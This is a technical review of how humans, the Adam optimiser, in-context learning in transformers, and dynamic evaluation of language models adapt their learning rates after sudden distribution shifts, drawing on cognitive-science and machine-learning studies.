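Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust their learning rate to how often their surroundings change. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. The screen showed the reward for each colour, but the volunteers had to use past outcomes to estimate how likely each was to be correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers did the phases in reverse order.

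The team fitted a delta rule to each volunteer's choices in the later part of each phase. Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first, and the average rate in each phase was within one standard error of an ideal Bayesian learner's. This learner estimated the task's volatility as it went along and had no learning rate for the researchers to adjust. Behrens and colleagues report in their supplement that it still predicted 87% of the volunteers' choices, against 85% for a delta rule with one fitted rate per person and 86% for one with two. These margins are small, but a more sensitive statistical measure of fit also favoured the Bayesian learner.

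A second experiment scanned the brains of 18 volunteers. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, followed the Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility while they looked at the outcome of a trial. The difference in learning rates between the phases was only a trend in this experiment, possibly because each phase had just 60 trials.

Later experiments also found that people learned faster when volatility was higher. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, mean learning rates were 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low and 0.75 with high. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* varied the volatility of wins and losses separately, and people learned faster from whichever was more volatile.

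An average over a whole phase can't show whether the learning rate rises just after a change. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010) examined individual trials in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*. Volunteers predicted the next number in a noisy series whose average occasionally jumped without warning. The fraction of the error by which they adjusted their prediction depended on the size of the error and the number of similar outcomes they had already seen. This fraction varied considerably between people, which the researchers attributed to different expectations about how often the average would change.

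Their model keeps the delta rule but recalculates its rate on every trial. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, a later study that uses a model of this type, gives the formula as

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here Ω is the probability that a change has just happened, and τ, which plays much the same role as the Kalman gain, is the learner's relative uncertainty about the current average. The learning rate therefore rises towards 1 when a change is probable and falls again as the new average becomes clear.

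An even simpler mechanism may approximate the full Bayesian calculation. In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) found that a few delta rules running in parallel, each with a different learning rate, could come close to it and match human performance. However, Wilson and colleagues published a correction in 2018 reporting an error that changed some of the results.

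### The Adam optimiser after a sudden shift

Developers seldom train large models with plain gradient descent. Their usual choice is Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight by that weight's recent gradients. For a gradient g, it updates two running averages:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. The full version adds a small constant ε to the denominator and a correction for the start of training. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how long past gradients affect the update.

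If the gradient is constant, Adam's m = g and √v = |g|, so the size of the step equals the learning rate, regardless of the size of the gradient. A lasting increase in error therefore doesn't make Adam's steps permanently larger, whereas it does with plain gradient descent. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* shows that, in the table of logits, plain gradient descent moves at a speed proportional to the average gradient, while Adam's speed depends on the ratio of that average to the noise. High-error data can still dominate the direction of Adam's update, though. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that Adam removed the effect of the gradients' overall size, but the data source with the largest gradients still dominated.

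Just after a jump, the two averages can be out of step. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, considered a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then becomes k times larger in the same direction. At the nth step after the jump, the step divided by the learning rate is

[β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)]

When k is very large, this becomes (1 − β₁ⁿ)/√(1 − β₂ⁿ). Both columns below use β₁ = 0.9.

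| Steps after the jump | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With β₂ = 0.999, the numerator nearly matches the new gradient after about two dozen steps, while the denominator still mostly reflects the old, small gradients. The update peaks at 6.6 times its intended size around step 12 and is still three times too large at step 100. With β₂ = 0.95, the update barely exceeds its intended size. If the two decay rates are equal, it can't exceed that size, because a weighted average is never larger than the root-mean-square of the same numbers with the same weights.

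Such a surge can damage a network. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. Under Adam's default settings, training soon diverged and most of the network's units stopped responding, although a fresh network could have learned the same labels perfectly. A larger ε and a faster decay for v prevented this. The experiment is an extreme case of concept shift, since every label changes at once and the new ones follow no pattern.

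More ordinary shifts may cause much smaller jumps in gradient size. Ellis and colleagues measured gradients in reinforcement learning, where the training target changes as the agent improves. In a survival game, the gradient grew by only about 29% after each change of target under standard Adam. For a jump of that size, their formula gives a peak step of about 1.3 times normal, even with β₂ = 0.999.

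They also tested two remedies on Atari games. The first reset only Adam's step counter after each change, so that the start-up correction shrank the next steps. This raised one type of agent's score from 28.8% to 65.7% of human level. The second also erased the two running averages, which lowered the score to 23.5%, so the old gradient information was evidently still useful. Because the measured jumps were so small, the team suggests that some of the gain may come from temporarily smaller steps rather than from preventing large ones.

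Stale averages can also destabilize training when the data hasn't shifted. *Adafactor* (2018) attributed instability in training to an out-of-date v and fixed it by capping oversized updates. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces spikes in training loss to periods when v keeps falling while gradients rise, in networks ranging from small ones to large transformers.

For language models, the usual β₂ is between 0.95 and 0.98, according to *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), so the worst of the surge probably doesn't arise in standard training. Updating a model during use could be different, because the batches are likely to be small. The same paper finds that small batches need a much higher β₂, and suggests taking the old β₂ to the power of the new batch size divided by the old. Going from 512 sequences per batch to one would turn 0.95 into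 0.9999, and the formula for a very large jump then gives a peak step of about 21 times normal. The paper's experiments used ordinary training data with no sudden shift, so following its rule in a changing setting could be risky.

*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) recommends setting Adam's two decay rates equal, based on extensive tests on language models with 160 million parameters. But equal rates did not improve on the defaults in the games Ellis and colleagues used. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) concludes from earlier work that equal rates can reduce some failures when the data changes, but aren't the best choice everywhere.

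Avoiding large steps doesn't guarantee fast recovery either. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on how far Adam can lag behind a moving target. A higher β₁ averages out more noise but keeps stale gradients for longer. In the paper's simulations, plain gradient descent tracked better when the target moved quickly and noise was low, while Adam did better when noise dominated. The problems were small and synthetic, and the proofs give only upper limits on the error, so the results don't establish that Adam must do worse under rapid change.

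### Noise or change

After a large error, a learner should use a higher learning rate if the error came from a change and a lower one if it came from noise. The learner often can't tell which from the error alone. Suppose a prediction in a task like Nassar and colleagues' misses by 40 points on a scale of 300, and changes happen on 10% of trials. The formula in *Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* gives a 97% probability of a change if prediction errors usually have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 8% if the standard deviation is 25 points. For τ = 0.1, the learner should move its prediction by about 39 points in the less noisy series and 7 in the noisier one.

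Text contains many surprises that a model can't learn from. A randomly generated serial number has a high log-loss every time, and training can't make the next one predictable. Its excess loss is zero, but a model in use can't calculate that without knowing the true distribution. A loss persistently above the entropy of the model's own predictions suggests that they are wrong, but a single high loss could be chance. Language-model designs that update more after a surprise, such as the memory in Titans, have the same problem.

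More observations help distinguish a change from noise, because errors caused by a change tend to point in the same direction, while noise tends to cancel out. Adam makes some use of this. With β₂ = 0.999, its typical step at the twelfth update after a very large jump in gradient size is about 2 times the learning rate if the gradients' signs are random, and 6.6 times if they all agree. At the first update, the step is 3.2 times the learning rate in both cases, because one gradient can't show whether the next will agree with it.

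Waiting for more evidence delays recovery and still leaves some doubt. When the learner with a 1% hazard rate starts to favor state B, at the sixth observation, it still gives state A a probability of about 35%. If its assumptions are correct, the source is still in state A roughly one time in three, and the six observations for B were misleading.

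## How a model with fixed weights adapts within its context

The weights of a frozen network determine how each new observation in its context changes its later predictions, so they amount to a learning rule acquired in training. How quickly the network recovers from a distribution shift depends on that rule.

### The Bayesian account

Suppose each training sequence comes from a task τ, which the training program picks at random with probability ψ(τ) and doesn't reveal to the network. Across the training set as a whole, the probability of a sequence x is a weighted average over tasks:

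ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x)

Here τ(x) is the probability of x under task τ. If the network gives the sequence probability ρ(x), its expected log-loss exceeds that of ξ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ξ ‖ ρ). As Genewein and colleagues explain, this divergence is zero only when ρ equals ξ, so no predictor that has to work out the task from the data can do better on average than the mixture.

The mixture predicts the next symbol by averaging the predictions of all the tasks. The weight on each task starts at ψ(τ). Each observation multiplies that weight by the probability the task gave to the observation, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. This update is Bayes' rule, so training on log-loss pushes a network towards Bayesian inference, even though nobody programmed it to do inference and the loss function doesn't refer to tasks. Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out the theory in 2019.

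The counting rule (c + ½)/(n + 1) is a mixture of this kind. It gives the exact predictions for strings of coin flips when each string has its own coin, drawn from a distribution that somewhat favours lopsided coins. A network trained on enough of these strings should make nearly the same predictions. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions ignore the earlier symbols cannot, in general, match the mixture. The network therefore needs some form of memory, which in a transformer is the context.

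Sang Michael Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2021. A document usually keeps to one topic and format for a while, so a model that infers both will predict the text better. A prompt with several worked examples resembles a document with a consistent format, so the model can infer the task in the same way.

The theory assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds the right weights, and that the task had some probability in training. The last assumption is needed because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a task that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability whatever examples the context contains. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail in deployment, for example when an agent receives a long objective that never appeared as a complete task in the training data. The paper examines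 when the agent could instead split the objective into subtasks that did appear. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a modest number of examples is enough when the training data is a mixture of tasks. They conclude that in this setting the model is identifying a task more than learning one.

### The gradient-descent account

On a rival account, the forward pass imitates gradient training on the examples in the prompt. Take a linear rule with coefficients w and the squared loss ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one gradient step with learning rate η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

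ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It takes the dot product of the new input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by the results. The match is exact if the layer omits the usual softmax. According to the literature review in *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer by hand and showed that ordinary training can arrive at the same weights.

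Additional layers can take further steps. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the rule is y = 2x. With η = 0.1, the estimated coefficient is 1.0 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, so each step halves the remaining error.

The two accounts often predict nearly the same behaviour. If the noise is Gaussian and the coefficients come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression. A few gradient steps from zero give something similar, because stopping early also keeps the coefficients small. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the standard experiment, which trains a transformer from scratch on many random linear functions. The trained network learned unseen functions from examples about as well as least squares, which is consistent with either account.

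Researchers still disagree about whether language models do anything like gradient descent. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) describe one objection in *Illusion or Algorithm?*: a hand-built layer shows what a transformer could compute, but the training data may determine what it actually computes.

Studies of language models' internals have found components that fit the idea that the model selects a task. Some attention heads carry a compact code for the task, known as a function vector, from the examples to the point where the model answers. Others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. In a 2025 comparison by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, cited by Rød and colleagues, larger models relied mainly on the function-vector heads when learning from a few examples.

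The choice of learning rule matters most after the rule behind the examples changes. Suppose a network fits one linear rule to its whole context and weights every example equally. After 12 examples of an old rule and k of a new one, with similar inputs, about 12/(12 + k) of the gap between the fitted coefficients and the new rule remains. Closing half the gap takes 12 new examples, and closing 90% takes 108. A Bayesian learner that allows for a switch can discount the old examples much sooner. Gradient descent could also do this if the attention layer gave old examples less weight, but the layer would learn to do so only if it lowered the training loss.

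### Learning when to expect a switch

To test whether training can supply that reason, Genewein and colleagues varied the timing of the hidden jumps in their 256-symbol strings of zeros and ones. The networks included transformers and LSTMs (an older design with a built-in memory cell).

When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a counting rule that resets at every true change point. In a harder pattern, a jump fell at the middle of the string with probability ½, then at the middle of each half with probability ½, and so on. The best possible predictor for this pattern has to average over a very large number of ways to divide the string. In the best of ten training runs, every network design except the simplest came close to that predictor's performance.

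The networks had learned the specific timing of changes in their training data. Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on the halving pattern and tested them on strings with random segment lengths. Networks that had fitted the halving pattern more closely tended to perform worse on the random lengths. Performance also declined, though not catastrophically, on strings of up to 4,096 symbols.

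Adaptation is similarly limited when the task stays constant within the prompt but differs from those in training. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, found that transformers doing linear regression withstood mild shifts better than a simpler network, but that both performed worse under severe ones. Part of this loss may come from how sharply attention concentrates on particular examples. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derived how concentrated attention should be to minimise error for a given shift. Adjusting the concentration also improved question answering in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B when the prompt's examples were noisy.

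### A transformer that averages over change points

In their regression study, Dudley and colleagues explicitly construct a transformer that handles a switch. The data follow y = w₁·x + noise up to a hidden change point and y = w₂·x + noise afterwards. If the change point were known, and the old rule held no information about the new one, the best prediction would be ridge regression on the later examples alone. If it is unknown, the best strategy is to make this prediction for every candidate change point k and average the predictions, weighted by the probability that the change came at k.

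Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer with four layers can approximate this average as closely as desired:

1. In the first layer, an attention head gives equal weight to every position so far, which produces running averages of xxᵀ, xy and y². Multiplying by the number of positions turns these into running sums.
2. The second layer has one attention head for each candidate k. The head retrieves the running sums at position k, and the layer subtracts them from the latest sums. The difference is the sum over the examples after k.
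3. The last two layers turn each set of sums into a ridge-regression prediction m(k) and calculate how probable the data would be if the change had come at k.
4. A softmax converts those probabilities into weights α(k), and the output is Σ α(k) m(k).

For example, suppose x is always 1, so the coefficient is the average of y, and the outputs are 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5. The running sums of xy are then 2, 4, 6, 11 and 16. If the change came after the third output, subtracting the third sum from the last gives 16 − 6 = 10 for the two later outputs, an average of 5, apart from a slight shrinkage towards zero that ridge regression adds. If it came after the second, the three later outputs add up to 16 − 4 = 12, an average of 4. The second hypothesis receives less weight because the first fits every output exactly, while under the second a 2 and two 5s must be noise around one value.

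The proof's formula for the weights contains a small error. It scores each hypothesis only on how well it fits the data after k, and wrongly cancels the terms for the earlier data, which also depend on k. In the example, a change after the fourth output also fits the later data perfectly, since only a single 5 is left. The evidence against that hypothesis is in the earlier data, because it groups the outputs 2, 2, 2 and 5 together before the change. The construction is easy to repair, because the second layer has already retrieved the running sums needed for the missing term.

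The number of attention heads grows with the number of candidates. If the network receives the exact change point, one head is enough. The proof covers a single change between linear rules. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

The team trained small transformers on sequences of 30 pairs, with a change point anywhere from 10 to 20. In all 5,000 test sequences, the change point was 12. Position codes in the input gave one version of the network the exact timing in advance, another the exact timing only after the change, and a third just the range of possible times. A fourth version received no information about the timing.

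When the rule changed, the version with advance notice stopped applying the old rule but had no data on the new one, so its error returned to roughly its baseline. The other three versions had errors almost ten times that level. One step later, the version given the timing at that point had caught up with the version given advance notice. The two that never received the timing needed several more examples to catch up. They performed alike because the change came between 10 and 20 in every training sequence, so even the version given no information had learned that range.

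The version given the range closely tracked exact Bayesian averaging over the same candidates, so its delay of several examples was close to the shortest possible for a predictor with that information. The results were much the same in a second experiment on sequences of 40 states, in which each state depended on the one before.

A network can also recover quickly by reusing old data. In another test, the new coefficients were close to the negative of the old ones. The network with advance notice matched a Bayesian baseline that negates the old estimate and uses it as a starting point. The network had evidently learned how the two rules were related, which the proof does not cover.

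Dudley and colleagues also gave TabPFN, an existing forecasting model, advance notice of changes without retraining it. They used records of infectious diseases in Thailand around changes of government policy. Adding the time to the policy change as an input cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The benefit shrank as data from the new period accumulated, because the model could then infer the change from that data. Adding the time to the nearest US central bank announcement also reduced the error in forecasts of interest rates and the S&P 500 share index. These tests measure the value of knowing a date in advance, so they provide little evidence about how quickly a model detects an unannounced change.

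### When old examples interfere

Rød and colleagues trained similar networks on sequences that each followed a single rule throughout, either linear or quadratic. The quadratic rules square the two inputs before multiplying them by their coefficients. At test time, the prompt contained up to 20 examples of one kind of rule, then up to 20 of the other, and ended with a question about the second kind.

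With no linear examples first, three or more quadratic examples brought the error almost to zero, as expected for a rule with only two unknown coefficients and data without noise. Linear examples at the start of the prompt raised the error, and more of them raised it further. Additional quadratic examples lowered it, each by less than the last. When only a few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase in error. Switching from quadratic to linear examples gave the same overall pattern.

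In one exception, a few linear examples reduced the network's error when it had very few quadratic ones. The researchers suspect that the linear examples biased the network towards quadratic rules with smaller coefficients, which are safer guesses when there is little evidence.

The speed of recovery also depended on the order of training:

| Training order | Linear to quadratic | Quadratic to linear |
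|---|---|---|
| Linear rules first, then only quadratic | Fastest recovery | Much higher error |
| Linear rules first, then both | Gradual recovery | Similar or slightly better |
| Both throughout, in random order | Slowest recovery | Similar or slightly better |

The network trained last on quadratic rules adapted to them fastest, but it had partly forgotten the linear ones. Its speed probably reflects a bias towards quadratic rules rather than a better ability to notice a change. Testing the switch in only one direction would have missed this. In the network trained in random order, a long run of linear examples left the error high, and further quadratic examples made little difference.

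A network trained only on stationary prompts has seen no switches, so in the Bayesian account its mixture contains no task that starts out linear and becomes quadratic. If the data were noisy, the network would resemble the learner that assumes the state never changes, which needs as much evidence after a switch as it had before. Without noise, no training task could have produced a prompt with several linear and several quadratic examples, so Bayes' rule gives no answer and the network is extrapolating. Slow recovery is therefore compatible with the Bayesian account, and the difference from Dudley and colleagues' results could come from the training sequences.

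The two studies also changed different things, the coefficients of a linear rule in one and the type of rule in the other. Neither trained the same network both with and without switches, which would be the direct test.

Training gives language models some practice with topic switches, because real documents change topic without warning. Earlier material in the context can still interfere with later answers. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, which answered every question correctly when each short story had its own context. With eight stories in the same context, accuracy fell to around 75%. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but removing the oldest ones kept performance stable. Vicuna is very old by current standards, so the figures are probably a poor guide to today's models.

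### Bayesian scaling laws

If a language model performs Bayesian inference over tasks, its accuracy should rise with the number of examples along a particular curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived it. After n examples, the expected probability of the correct next answer is

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

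Here P⁺ is the probability of the correct answer under the right task, and P⁻ is its probability under the other tasks. The prior weights on the right task and on the others are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. K measures how much the model learns from each example.

With ρ⁺ = 0.01, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2 and K = 1, the probability of a correct answer is 0.21 with no examples, 0.22 with one, 0.44 with three and 0.75 with five. Doubling K would halve the number of examples needed to reach a given probability.

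Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small transformers trained on artificial text from five random sources, using a design by Xie and colleagues. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be, since the training text drew on all five sources equally. When Arora and colleagues fitted the law to only the first 5% of each curve, its error on the rest was 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for a power law, the next best formula.

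They then fitted the law to seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for three non-Bayesian formulas, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Since the other formulas fit equally well, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. The law also assumes that all the examples come from one task and are equally informative, so it cannot describe a change of task partway through a prompt.

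### Prior knowledge against the prompt

Under this law, even a strong prior against the right task delays adaptation only a little. With the figures above, each example multiplies the odds on the right task by four, so if the prior odds were 16 times smaller, the model would need two more examples.

Flipped labels are a harder case, such as a prompt of film reviews in which every positive review is labeled "negative" and vice versa. If a model gives the usual label a probability of 0.95 under the ordinary task and 0.05 under a flipped version, each flipped example multiplies the odds on the flipped task by 19. Five examples would overcome a prior of one in a million. A model that kept giving the usual labels after dozens of examples would either be treating the examples as much weaker evidence or have no flipped task to select.

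With random labels, by contrast, a model can still recognise the kind of task. Niu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sewon Min and colleagues in which models often classified correctly even when the labels were randomly permuted. They also cite a 2023 finding by Jerry Wei and colleagues that small models depended heavily on the usual meaning of the labels, while large ones could learn from labels unrelated to the task. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results for arbitrary symbols, which came from similarly old models.

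Good performance may also come from text the model memorised in training. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found a very strong correlation between memorisation and performance when adding examples to the prompt improved results. Examples without labels were the most effective at bringing out memorised data. But a correlation on public benchmarks can't show that memorisation caused the improvement.

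Niu and colleagues reduced the chance of memorisation by building patterns from randomly chosen tokens, which are unlikely to have appeared together in training text. Pythia models, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, could still detect and continue the patterns, so memorisation isn't the whole explanation. But they did worse when the tokens were rare, even though the pattern was the same. A program that only followed the pattern would do equally well with any tokens. The results suggest that the models have a general ability to match patterns, but that this ability still depends on the statistics of the training data.

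Further training can also change the balance between prior and prompt. When Arora and colleagues trained their small transformers on just one of the five sources, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that source once there was enough data. Examples from the other four sources then had to outweigh a stronger prior. Larger models needed more data before the prior shifted.

Giving unusual tasks more weight in training could make them easier to select later. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) reports that heavy-tailed training distributions make task selection more robust under a shift but harm generalisation, especially when data are scarce.

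### Is it learning?

Several researchers doubt that models learn new tasks from their context. Wang et al. (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, argue that a model facing an unfamiliar task tends to apply whichever function it learned in training gives a low error in the new context. This could look like rapid adaptation if one of those functions fits reasonably well.

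In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, the broadest sceptical study, de Wynter (2025) accepts that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but finds it limited in practice. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, an education site, four language models attempted nine families of formal tasks with 0 to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Accuracy often peaked between 50 and 100 examples, according to TechTalks (2025), which is more than the term "few-shot learning" implies.

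As the number of examples grew, the choice of model, the style of prompt and the distribution of the examples made less difference to accuracy. But the models remained sensitive to test inputs that differed from the examples, particularly with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its reasoning. Accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this is not a robust way to learn. An earlier abstract of *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* was milder, calling in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm, but limited" in its ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

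Of these findings, the failures on unfamiliar inputs are the strongest evidence against learning, because a model that had learned the rule should have been able to apply it there too. The convergence with more examples is compatible with learning, since a system that had learned the correct rule would also stop depending on which examples it had learned from. A Bayesian learner would also show uneven accuracy on similar tasks if its training had made some of them far more probable than others.

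Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) is relevant. It tested models on formal languages increasingly distant from the one they had learned, and found that in-context learning and further training of the weights generalised almost equally well. If this holds more widely, weak generalisation is not specific to learning from a prompt. The models differed from one another much more when learning in context than after further training. Repeating the same examples also made in-context learning worse, so a developer with only a few examples of a new convention can't compensate by repeating them in the prompt.

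## Updating the weights while the model is in use

Existing text supplies the correct next token at every position, so a program can train a language model on the text as the model reads it. The simplest version lowers the log-loss on many unfamiliar documents by several per cent, mostly by adjusting to their vocabulary and style, but it stores facts poorly. Researchers have had better results with models trained in advance to use their own updates.

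### Dynamic evaluation

Dynamic evaluation splits a document into chunks, typically of 128 tokens, and repeats four steps:

1. The model predicts each token in the chunk from the text before it.
2. The program records the log-loss.
3. It takes a gradient step on that loss.
4. It moves on to the next chunk with the new weights.

The program records the loss on each piece of text before updating the weights on it, so the model's score doesn't benefit from having already trained on that text. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) cites a 2019 test by Krause and colleagues in which the method lowered a transformer's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.3 to 16.4, a drop in loss of 0.11 nats per word.

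At Google DeepMind, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, studied how the benefit depends on the size of the shift. They trained transformers of 150 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, then trained some of them further on up to 10,000 books published before 1919. The test was a single stream of 100 other books from the same collection, 11.8 million tokens in all. These are typical results for a model already tuned to books:

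| Weights during the test | Total loss (million nats) | Reported loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 26.73 | 2.26 |
| Updated throughout | 26.38 | 2.23 |
| Updated, but reset at each new book | 26.20 | 2.20 |

The last figure should probably be 2.22, since 26.20 divided by 11.8 is 2.22. Based on the totals, updating with resets reduced the loss by about 2%.

The updated models often needed thousands of tokens to clearly outperform the frozen one. At the start of a new book, the model without resets often did worse than the frozen model because it had specialised in the previous books. Resetting the weights for each book fixed this, but required information about where each book started. The reset restored the tuned weights, not an untrained network, so the model lost what it had learned from the last book but kept its general ability in English. Rannen-Triki and colleagues leave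 automatic detection of reset points to later work.

Updating helped most when the model had no earlier training on books. The advantage shrank with more tuning, then levelled off above zero, perhaps because every book differs somewhat from the average book. For the same amount of computation, a model with a 512-token window and weight updates did better without tuning, but a 2,048-token window did better after extensive tuning. The team tried four learning rates and reported only the best, so a system that had to choose its rate in advance would probably do slightly worse.

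### Results on current open models

Saka's single-author preprint applies dynamic evaluation to much newer models. The method took one plain gradient step per 128 tokens and reset the weights for each document. In the last quarter of the network, it updated only part of the MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. The model could attend to the previous 2,048 tokens. In the table, "standard" models use ordinary softmax attention, and "hybrid" models use linear attention, which takes less compute, in three out of four blocks.

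| Model | Attention | Books | Gain (nats per token) | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Standard | 98 | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 20 | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Standard | 20 | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% |

Each gain is for the best learning rate tried on that model, but Qwen3-1.7B gained at least 0.12 nats at every rate across a hundredfold range. In a second test, both Qwen3 models improved on all 100 court opinions, by about 0.15 nats.

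Much of the gain came early. Over the first tenth of a book, which allows only about 25 updates, Qwen3-1.7B's loss was already 0.13 nats below the frozen model's, and by the last tenth it was 0.24 nats below. The gain came faster than in the DeepMind study, but Saka's models had not been specially tuned on old books and so had more to gain. Open models of this kind are also usually tuned to follow instructions, so some of the early gain might come from adjusting back to plain prose.

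Saka compared the updates with a longer context on 20 of the books. Qwen3-1.7B's loss was 3.093 nats with its 2,048-token window, 3.091 with the full 32,000 tokens, and 2.922 with the short window and weight updates. Saka argues that attention copies from earlier text, while the gradient steps make the document's vocabulary and register more probable everywhere. In the abstract, Saka claims that the updates help more than a longer context for all three standard models, but the paper reports the comparison only for the smallest, which may be unusually poor at using a long context.

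Saka also tried two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting from left to right. One model's loss fell by about 8% and the other's by 17 to 20%, though these losses are not comparable with those in the table. At the learning rate that suited the Qwen3 models, one of the diffusion models diverged on its first book, with its loss rising from 9.3 to 41.6. A lower learning rate and a limit on the size of each step prevented this.

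### Why hybrid models gain so little

The linear-attention layers in the hybrid models already perform something close to a gradient step at every token. Each layer keeps a matrix S that links keys to values, both of which are vectors computed from the text. When a new key k and value v arrive, the layer changes S as follows:

S → S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here Sk is the value the layer would currently retrieve for that key, so v − Sk is the retrieval error. This update is the delta rule again, and it equals one gradient step on ½‖v − Sk‖² with learning rate β.

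The network computes β from its input, so training can teach it when to update S quickly. In the gated version that these models use, it can also learn when to let the old contents of S decay. The model's weights are usually described as frozen, and S as part of its temporary state. The error is the difference between a stored vector and a new one within the layer, not the model's error on the next token.

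Saka argues that this built-in learning leaves little for dynamic evaluation to add. At the learning rate that worked best for Qwen3-4B, the updates made the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B worse on all 12 books tested. The explanation is plausible, but the models come from different releases, so differences in training data or methods could also account for the gap. Training two models that differ only in their attention layers would be a firmer test.

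### What the updates store

If the updates stored a document's contents, a model could answer questions about passages that had left its context window. To test this, Saka compared a frozen model with the whole document in context, the same model with only the last 2,048 tokens, and an updated model that had read the whole document but answered with only the last 2,048 tokens in context. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in long documents, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87% with a full 4,000-token document, 40% with only the last 2,048 tokens, and 38% with the updates. Results on the other retrieval tasks were similar. On one benchmark, the updates seemed to recover 5 points, but this fell to 1.3 when Saka used more questions.

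These tests involved very little training, because the chunks were 512 tokens long and a 4,000-token document allowed only about eight updates. When Qwen3-4B was trained on individual facts instead, one gradient step on a new fact did not change its answers. After 20 passes at a higher learning rate, it answered the original wording correctly every time, but it answered a rephrased question correctly only half the time, compared with 83% when the fact was in its prompt.

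After the program wrote 30 facts in a row, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of this fall was due to formatting, because in 94 of 200 answers the model omitted the marker required for scoring. With a more lenient scorer, the score still fell from 86% to 72%. This damage remained after training finished, unlike the stability gap.

Training on decisions worked much better than training on statements. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to judge whether sets of three whole numbers followed a hidden rule. After training on a sentence stating the rule, it could recite the sentence perfectly, but its judgments stayed at chance. Saka then recorded the model's judgments with the rule in its prompt and trained it to reproduce them without the prompt. Its AUROC reached 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved with the rule in the prompt,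 and training of this kind changed its GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points. The comparison of side effects is uneven because one test used 30 facts in a 4-billion-parameter model and the other used one rule in a model twice the size.

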